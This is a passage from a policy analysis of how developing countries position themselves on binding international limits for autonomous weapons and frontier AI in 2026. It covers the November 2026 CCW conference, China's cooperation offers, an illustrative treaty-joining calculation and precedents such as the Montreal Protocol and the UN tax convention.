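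The day before, 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. They included Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement domestically, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

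Pakistan and Indonesia want limits on autonomous weapons, while Russia and Iran resist them, so membership in the organisation is a poor guide to a government's view of binding rules. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) saw the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica.

Participants from 97 countries and international organisations, including academics and business people, issued a vision document in Xiong'an in October 2026. It does not commit their governments. In the passage on AI, reprinted in Xinhua's *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布《论坛愿景文件》* (2026), they wanted the UN to be the main forum, favoured open-source cooperation and easier access to AI services, and said that AI must always stay under human control. They offered no money or computing power and proposed no binding rules.

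The table compares the main offers with what had followed by November 2026.

| Offer | Main promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| China, September 2024 | Help in five areas, with ten training programmes by the end of 2025 | "Several" workshops, by a Chinese account |
| China, July 2026 | 5,000 training places, six joint centres, weather warnings for 30 countries | Too early to judge; the training runs for five years |
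| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation and help for developing countries | 38 founding members, not yet fully operating |
| United States, since 2025 | Sales of complete AI packages | Chip licences for companies in rich Gulf states |
| UN panel and dialogue | Evidence on AI and a forum for all governments | Panel appointed, first dialogue held |
| Global fund for AI | Target of $3 billion | No government has a duty to pay |

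The Chinese account of the workshops, from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference (2026), does not give the number of workshops held, so it does not show whether China held all ten.

The biggest transfer so far may be the capable open-weight models that Chinese companies release, which developers in Lagos or Jakarta can use without their governments signing anything. These models help poorer countries more than seminars in Shanghai do, but they also weaken the bargain, because a government that already has free access has less reason to accept limits to get it.

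### When would access be enough?

A simple calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, can show when access might change a government's decision. Suppose that joining a treaty is worth

s × p + t − c

where s is the gain if rivals comply, p is the chance that they do, t is the value of the technology or aid received, and c is the value of the capability given up. A positive result means that joining pays.

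| Illustration | s | p | t | c | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unthreatened country, no transfer | 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | −2 |
| Unthreatened country, with transfer | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 5 | +1 |
| Threatened country, same transfer | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 12 | −6 |
| Threatened country, rivals very likely to comply | 10 | 0.9 | 3 | 12 | 0 |

In the first case, a 30 per cent chance of a gain of 10 is worth 3, which is less than the 5 given up. A transfer worth 3 makes joining worthwhile. The threatened country expects to need the weapon, so it values what it gives up at 12, and the same transfer leaves it 6 worse off. With that transfer, it becomes indifferent to joining only when the chance that its rivals comply reaches 90 per cent.

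In theory, more aid could also persuade the threatened country to accept limits. At a 30 per cent chance of compliance, it would need a transfer worth 9, three times as much. Few donors would pay that, and a government that fears invasion may not accept any number of training courses as a substitute for weapons. Verification raises the chance of compliance, because inspections make cheating riskier and give warning of it. But without a transfer, even certain compliance would leave the country at −2, so it would want both aid and verification.

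The example probably understates how much verification matters, because a threatened country also gains more if its rivals comply. With s at 20, the threatened country in the third row would be at −3 and would be indifferent at a 45 per cent chance of compliance. Each improvement in verification would be worth twice as much to it. This is closer to the situation of Pakistan, which would gain a great deal if India gave up autonomous weapons but very little from a treaty that India could quietly ignore.

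The calculation also shows why old grievances matter, since they make governments doubt suppliers' promises. A government that sees a 50% chance of suppliers keeping their word will count a promised transfer of 3 as 1.5, and the unthreatened country's net benefit from joining falls from +1 to −0.5. That country would need to be at least two-thirds sure of getting the transfer to avoid losing by joining. Money paid into a fund in advance would therefore win more support than a larger promise.

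Some countries would give up almost nothing by accepting limits. Costa Rica has no army, so it loses nothing by renouncing autonomous weapons, and it has asked for a treaty without demanding much in return. The countries that could be won over with access to the technology are those that have more interest in it than Costa Rica but, unlike Pakistan, no urgent military need for it. Indonesia and Brazil may be examples, although Brazil already wants a treaty.

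However, verification is hard to provide because an owner can change a drone's software after inspectors leave. Chatham House, a British research institute, says that China cannot accept checks on frontier models that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through international agreements. So the two countries with the most to offer poorer states are the least willing to accept outside checks.

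### Do demands for transfer help or delay a deal?

The best example of a demand for transfers helping a treaty comes from outside arms control. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which were then common in refrigerators. China and India stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and that poorer ones could not afford the substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund of $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member now belongs.

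This worked for several reasons. The fund paid the extra cost of switching to new chemicals, and accountants could estimate that cost. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The chemicals China and India were giving up had replacements, and neither country needed refrigerants to defend itself. In terms of the illustration, c was low and the transfer was believable.

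From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have created an international organisation with inspectors. Some developing countries, including Iran, wanted the protocol to strengthen Article X and restrain the Australia Group's export controls, while Western governments wanted to keep those controls. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, members still disagreed widely on many parts of the draft by early 2001, and the basic disagreements included export controls and the scope of on-site visits. The United States rejected the draft that July, and the convention still has no inspectors.

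The demand for transfer was not the only cause of that failure. American officials also said that visits would miss cheaters while exposing company secrets and work on defences against biological weapons, and they might have rejected even a protocol without trade provisions. But the dispute over export controls took up years of negotiations and gave opponents another reason to refuse.

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same dispute and still reached agreement. In August 1992, weeks before the negotiators finished the text, the members of the Australia Group promised to review their export controls, with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied with the treaty. This promise helped developing countries to accept the treaty, which nearly every state has since joined. The group still maintains its controls, and its promise has become a grievance in talks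 on other treaties.

In AI, donors can put a price on requests for training, computing power or a global fund and pay in instalments, as in the Montreal case. A demand that the United States lift its controls on chips or models is closer to the biological weapons case, because Washington considers those controls part of its security and would rather lose the treaty than give them up.

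## Can a coalition for binding limits be built from these positions?

Enough governments want binding limits on autonomous weapons to write a treaty among themselves. In November 2026 they tried to begin one inside the CCW, where the main military powers have a veto, but secured only two more years of talks. No comparable group exists for frontier AI, since only 26 governments had backed compulsory testing by late September and few of them were developing countries.

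### The November conference

CCW parties received two proposals for a protocol in October. One, from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, called for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Løvold writes for Lex International, a Geneva group that campaigns for a treaty. The seven states did not list any weapons to ban, which avoided an argument about the list before talks began.

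Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, was to chair the committee handling the question. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), he circulated a slower plan on 23 October, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

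Russia first objected to procedure. Two annual CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November, one on mines and booby traps and the other on unexploded munitions, ended without adopting their agendas because Russia insisted that observers speak only at the end of the day, and that their whole segment stop if any party complained of a breach (Løvold 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). It was targeting the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto", and Panama and the United States also objected. The following Monday, Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference.

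The conference recovered, and early in the week a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. The table follows the text through the closed meetings, as described in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
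|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, legal status open |
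| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument, content and legal status open |

According to JURIST, the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the group should work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He was describing the two-tier approach, but the agreed mandate no longer mentions prohibitions. Deen reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked the conference by video for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

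The new mandate still goes a little further than the old one. Since 2023 the group had been working on "a set of elements of an instrument", in the words of its United Nations (2025) mandate, and now it has to draft the instrument.

"Elaborate" is also a stronger verb than the campaigners' reaction suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted the finished treaty. But that committee had to produce a convention from the start. In 2014 the UN Human Rights Council told another group to elaborate a binding instrument on business and human rights, and by the end of 2025 it had still not finished. The Geneva group has not agreed on the legal form of its instrument, and it has no way to outvote a government that wants delay.

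### Who prevented a stronger mandate?

Russia was fairly clearly responsible for the last change. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Løvold's account comes from a group that wanted a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Thöni confirmed part of it, telling AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", though he did not name them.

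By 2:00 on Saturday, before Russia's last objection, the supporters of a treaty had already dropped the requirement that the result be binding, and this was the more important loss. If Russia had then accepted the text, the group would have had a mandate to negotiate, but the result could have been only a declaration. That would have satisfied the United States, which wanted voluntary norms, so Washington shares the responsibility with Russia.

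India's part is harder to establish. According to Civilsdaily, an Indian exam-coaching site that summarises the news, Lex International had named India as an opponent before the conference, along with the United States, Russia and Israel. Løvold's own organisation regarded India as an opponent and he had no reason to spare it, yet he blames only Russia and the United States for the final night. Most likely, India had no need to object. It had asked in September for more time to deliberate, and it has long wanted an instrument agreed by consensus whose legal nature remains open. Russia and the United States obtained both for it. Since the final meetings were closed, India may also have resisted without anyone reporting it.

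Developing countries did more to promote a treaty than to stop one. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were three of the seven sponsors, and a Peruvian drafted the compromise. Pakistan told delegates that the conference's decision would make or break the convention's credibility. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. The group's director put the number opposed at about a dozen (Edwards 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

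The same governments had to make the concessions because the expert group's mandate was about to expire, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed out in August. Without an agreement, there would have been no official talks that included the weapons' producers. Supporters of limits could still have refused the weak text. In 2011 about 50 states, many of them from Latin America and Africa, refused a CCW protocol on cluster munitions that the United States wanted, because most of them had already joined a stricter treaty. In 2026 there was no such treaty on autonomous weapons.

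Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, concluded that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", the Associated Press reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The supporters now have to decide whether to wait for 2028 or start elsewhere.

### A CCW protocol

A protocol agreed by consensus in Geneva is the only one of the three routes that could include India from the start. It also suits Pakistan, which wants India bound by the same text, and Brazil and South Africa, which want the producers to take part in the negotiations. Indonesia, Egypt, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya would have no vote on it unless they first joined the convention.

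The best precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which has about 110 parties. The ICRC (2026) cites it as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before its use becomes widespread. The United States, Russia, China and India all joined. But they gave up little by doing so, since few armies' plans depended on blinding people and soldiers could still use lasers to aim. Autonomous functions, by contrast, are already part of air defence and loitering munitions.

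The record on common weapons is poorer. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only partial limits on landmines, and they never agreed a protocol on cluster munitions. The convention's meetings have also become easier to block. Reaching Critical Will recorded that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into a requirement, so any government can gain leverage by withholding agreement.

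The next American president takes office in January 2029, after the expert group's two years end, so supporters waiting for a change of policy in Washington would need another extension.

If Russia and the United States do agree, the protocol will probably restate existing law. It would still be somewhat useful to Pakistan or Sierra Leone, because governments would find it harder to claim that the law doesn't cover machines that choose targets. But it would not stop anyone from building a weapon that current law permits.

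### A negotiation mandated by the General Assembly

The Assembly can call a treaty conference by majority vote and let that conference also decide by vote. This route would give full rights to the developing countries outside the CCW, including Indonesia, Egypt, Nigeria and most Caribbean states. CARICOM could use the conference to raise policing and trafficking, which the CCW can hardly address.

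India would be the most important country missing from the coalition. It stayed away from the UN General Assembly's 2017 conference on banning nuclear weapons and objects to any rival to the CCW talks in Geneva. South Africa might reluctantly attend talks held elsewhere. Pakistan has said that other UN bodies can complement the CCW, but it also stayed away in 2017, when its own nuclear weapons were at issue, and it would have little reason to accept limits without India.

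Some of the 163 votes of October 2026 would be lost on a resolution to convene a conference, but a resolution can pass with far fewer. The 98 states counted in Geneva are about half the UN's membership, and many of the other half would abstain or stay away.

The Arms Trade Treaty is one of two arms control precedents in the UN General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference. Its sponsors took the unchanged text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. India, Indonesia, Egypt, China and Russia abstained. The treaty requires members to assess the risk that exported weapons will be used in war crimes. It now has about 115 parties, including China, which joined in 2020. The United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not become a party.

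The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has done less to change the behaviour of nuclear-armed states. It passed by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, and had 74 parties by late 2025, but no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it. Its members can claim to have strengthened the stigma against these weapons, though nobody has found a good way to measure that effect.

The cybercrime convention suggests that a treaty can succeed even when many states oppose opening the talks. The General Assembly opened those talks in 2019 by only 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. The United States and the Europeans voted no but took part to protect their interests, and in December 2024 the Assembly adopted the text without a vote. For talks on autonomous weapons to follow the same course, Washington and Moscow would have to fear what a conference might write without them, which they did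 not in the case of the nuclear ban.

### A treaty among willing states

Some governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Løvold reports that Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway before the conference to prepare such a "parallel process". Afterwards, the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for taking the issue elsewhere (*Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026).

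Costa Rica, Mexico, the Philippines and Sierra Leone would be natural members of a coalition that negotiated a treaty outside the UN. Pakistan and Egypt probably would not join, since both have refused to support arms treaties written that way. India would stay out, and Brazil, which never joined the cluster munitions convention, might too. This route would therefore most easily attract the countries with the least to give up.

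The table compares the earlier treaties. The figures for parties are approximate and date from the turn of 2025 to 2026.

| Treaty | Route | Support at the start | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | CCW | Consensus | 110 |
| Landmines, 1997 | Willing states | 122 signed at once | 160 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Willing states | 107 adopted the text | 110 |
| Arms trade, 2013 | General Assembly | 154 voted yes | 115 |
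| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | General Assembly | 122 voted yes | 74 |

The number of parties to the two General Assembly treaties eventually reached about 75 and 61 per cent of the yes votes. If the 98 supporters of a binding instrument joined at the same rates, a treaty on autonomous weapons would have roughly 60 to 75 parties after about a decade. This estimate is cautious, because the landmine treaty did far better, growing by a third after its signing ceremony. It drew in many poor countries that had mines in their own soil, and it offered them help with clearance.

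The stand-alone treaties also achieved more in practice than the nuclear ban. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and the number of countries producing mines has fallen from more than 50 to about a dozen. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013, but have since risen above 6,000 a year, largely because of newer wars. Members of the cluster munitions convention had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 179 million bomblets, by the end of 2023.

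Non-members felt some of this pressure, but it did not always restrain them. The United States barely used landmines for decades, then sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and landmines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty because of Russia. In March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the Geneva talks, raised the risk of a breakaway treaty in a Reuters report by Le Poidevin, which also mentioned those withdrawals.

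A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover fewer things that can be counted, because it would partly restrict software. The stronger argument for a treaty without the producers is that manufacturers would have a smaller market for autonomous weapons that target people if many buyers of armed drones promised not to acquire them. But Pakistan, the largest customer for Turkish arms, would probably not join.

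History also suggests that such a treaty can begin when one government starts separate talks after the CCW falls short. In 1996, a few months after the CCW settled for partial limits on landmines, Canada invited governments to write a ban, and the treaty was ready in just over a year. In November 2006, a CCW review conference failed to agree on talks about cluster munitions. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a separate process the same day, and 107 states adopted a treaty 18 months later. As prime minister, Støre joined with Finland to launch the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI.

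The November 2026 result gave no government such a clear reason to leave the CCW. Because the CCW did agree on something, governments that prefer Geneva can say that the talks deserve their two years. Among the seven sponsors, Brazil is the most likely to say so, and a breakaway without Brazil would lose much of its claim to speak for developing countries. The supporters could still prepare a text in the meantime. If they finished one by 2028, they would have an alternative they could threaten to use, which they lacked in November.

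The group that would have to negotiate binding limits is partly European. A November 2025 working paper lists 44 states as ready to negotiate on the Geneva draft (United Nations, 2025). Twenty-one belonged to the G77, including Nigeria and Thailand, which are not parties to the CCW, and 20 were European, including France and Germany. India and South Africa were not on the list. Stop Killer Robots noted that the group included both states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and countries that might suffer most from them. Any coalition on weapons would include both rich and poor countries, unlike the one through which developing countries won a treaty negotiation on tax.

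### Why tax united developing countries

Since the 1960s the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has written most of the rules that decide which government may tax a multinational company. In 2023 the African Group proposed a UN framework convention to replace that arrangement. The UN General Assembly's Second Committee approved the draft resolution by 125 votes to 48, with 9 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on International Tax Cooperation*. Only four G77 members abstained: Costa Rica, El Salvador, Peru and the United Arab Emirates.

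The decisive vote, like the dispute in Geneva, was over one word. Britain proposed deleting "convention" and leaving only "framework", which would have turned a plan for binding law into a plan for cooperation. It said this compromise could win consensus. Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, said the change "denies us a voice", and the committee rejected it by 107 votes to 55, with 16 abstentions. Three years later, supporters of a weapons protocol faced the same kind of amendment in a forum where they could not vote it down.

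The opponents then tried to bring the consensus rule into the tax talks. In 2024 the European Union complained that a paragraph of that year's draft resolution did not mention decision-making by broad consensus. Singapore raised a similar concern but voted yes. The committee approved the draft, which adopted the terms of reference for the talks, by 125 to 9 with 46 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. Argentina was the only G77 member to vote no.

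South Africa warmly supported the tax convention and attacked "rich country clubs", yet it wants weapons talks to stay in a body where rich countries have a veto. These positions are consistent because a developing country can tax a foreign company on its own territory without Washington's agreement, but it cannot stop a foreign army from using a weapon that the army's government permits.

The limited support for the November 2026 draft on AI governance may have less to do with AI than it seems. The table compares that vote with three other divisive votes on technology and money.

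| Text | Proposed by | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime treaty talks, 2019, Assembly | Russia | 79 | 60 | 33 |
| Peaceful uses of technology, 2021, Assembly | China | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| Tax convention, 2023, committee | African Group | 125 | 48 | 9 |
| AI governance, 2026, committee | Russia | 79 | 57 | 47 |

The number of no votes hardly changes, because Western governments and their allies vote together on all four texts. But more developing countries abstain or stay away when Russia or China is the author. Russia's support alone does not put them off, since Russia also spoke in favor of the tax convention. These votes suggest that an AI text from the African Group would do better than the same text from Russia, though four votes on different subjects cannot prove it.

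Tax was also an easier subject to build a coalition around than AI. Finance ministries can estimate how much revenue they lose when companies move profits abroad, and almost every developing country loses some. Even the Bahamas, whose second-largest industry is financial services, voted for the tax convention. The benefits of AI rules are harder to estimate and less evenly spread. India wants to build its own models, the Gulf states have chip deals with Washington, and many small countries mainly want access. The tax campaign also had a single target that everyone already knew, the OECD rules. Frontier AI has no equivalent because hardly any binding international rules exist yet.

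Developing countries were not fully united on tax either. Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru, which are among the strongest supporters of a weapons treaty, abstained on tax, as did Mexico. Costa Rica and Mexico are members of the OECD, and Peru is applying to join. Austria, Belgium and Ireland did not support the 2023 tax text, and New Zealand voted against its successor. The tax coalition therefore cannot simply take over the campaign for a weapons treaty, because the campaign would lose the European governments that help to lead it and gain few that have not already voted yes on weapons.

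The UN tax convention might be a more useful precedent for frontier AI, where the G77's 133 votes could open treaty talks over Western objections. Like the convention, compulsory testing would mainly affect companies based elsewhere, and countries with large markets could enforce it themselves by blocking sales of untested models. The difficulty is persuading governments to support compulsory testing. The African Group had a specific tax rule it wanted to change, while the G77 has asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI without saying what any company should have to do.

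The tax talks also show that a majority cannot make a powerful country take part. The United States walked out of the first negotiating session in February 2025. The other countries continued, and their text is due in 2027, but a convention without the home of the largest technology companies will raise less tax than its supporters hoped.

### Linking weapons limits to access to civilian AI

If developing countries agree least about limits and most about access, a single bargain might unite them. They would accept binding rules on autonomous weapons, and perhaps on the most dangerous civilian models, in return for computing power, training and an assurance of supply.

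Supporters of a link can point to the precedent of the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and argue that a single bargain would cover the military uses of AI that fall between the two UN processes. Many governments already think of military AI and AI for development together. In a February 2026 speech to the Conference on Disarmament, India's foreign secretary discussed both human oversight of military AI and India's summit on AI for development, according to News On AIR (2026), but he did not make one depend on the other.

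A link could also change which governments pay attention. Most African delegations have little to say about autonomous weapons, but all of their governments have a ministry that wants data centres or trained engineers. If a weapons protocol came with money, these governments might send experts to Geneva who now stay at home.

The first argument against a package is how governments have voted. At least four of the seven sponsors of the weapons protocol voted against the Russian AI draft, and Brazil and Mexico voted for it. A package would bring that dispute into the one group that had avoided it. Governments such as Costa Rica, which want a treaty and ask for nothing in exchange, would have to wait for others to agree on the terms.

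Linking weapons limits to technology transfer or development aid also gives opponents more ways to refuse. The United States could reject a weapons protocol by objecting to a clause on technology transfer, without having to defend autonomous weapons. Russia could do the same with a dispute over development aid. Under the consensus rule, one country's objection is enough to block the protocol.

Offering access to computing power would also not win over the governments whose absence matters most. India's objections concern China, human rights law and the choice of forum, and Iran uses drones as a substitute for an air force. Neither is likely to give up a weapon in exchange for computing time. A bargain could move uncommitted countries such as Indonesia, but most of them already vote yes at the UN in New York, so the gain would be more active support from countries that now support limits quietly.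 That would help the coalition, but probably less than losing European sponsors would hurt it.

A smaller link would avoid much of this risk. A protocol could promise help with the work it requires, such as testing weapons before purchase and training lawyers to review them. Few developing countries have the staff for this work. Donors could estimate the cost, as they did for the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, and the clause would not affect American chip controls. Computing power and access to frontier models could stay in the Assembly's civilian process, where developing countries can vote and no one has yet tried an African or Latin American draft.
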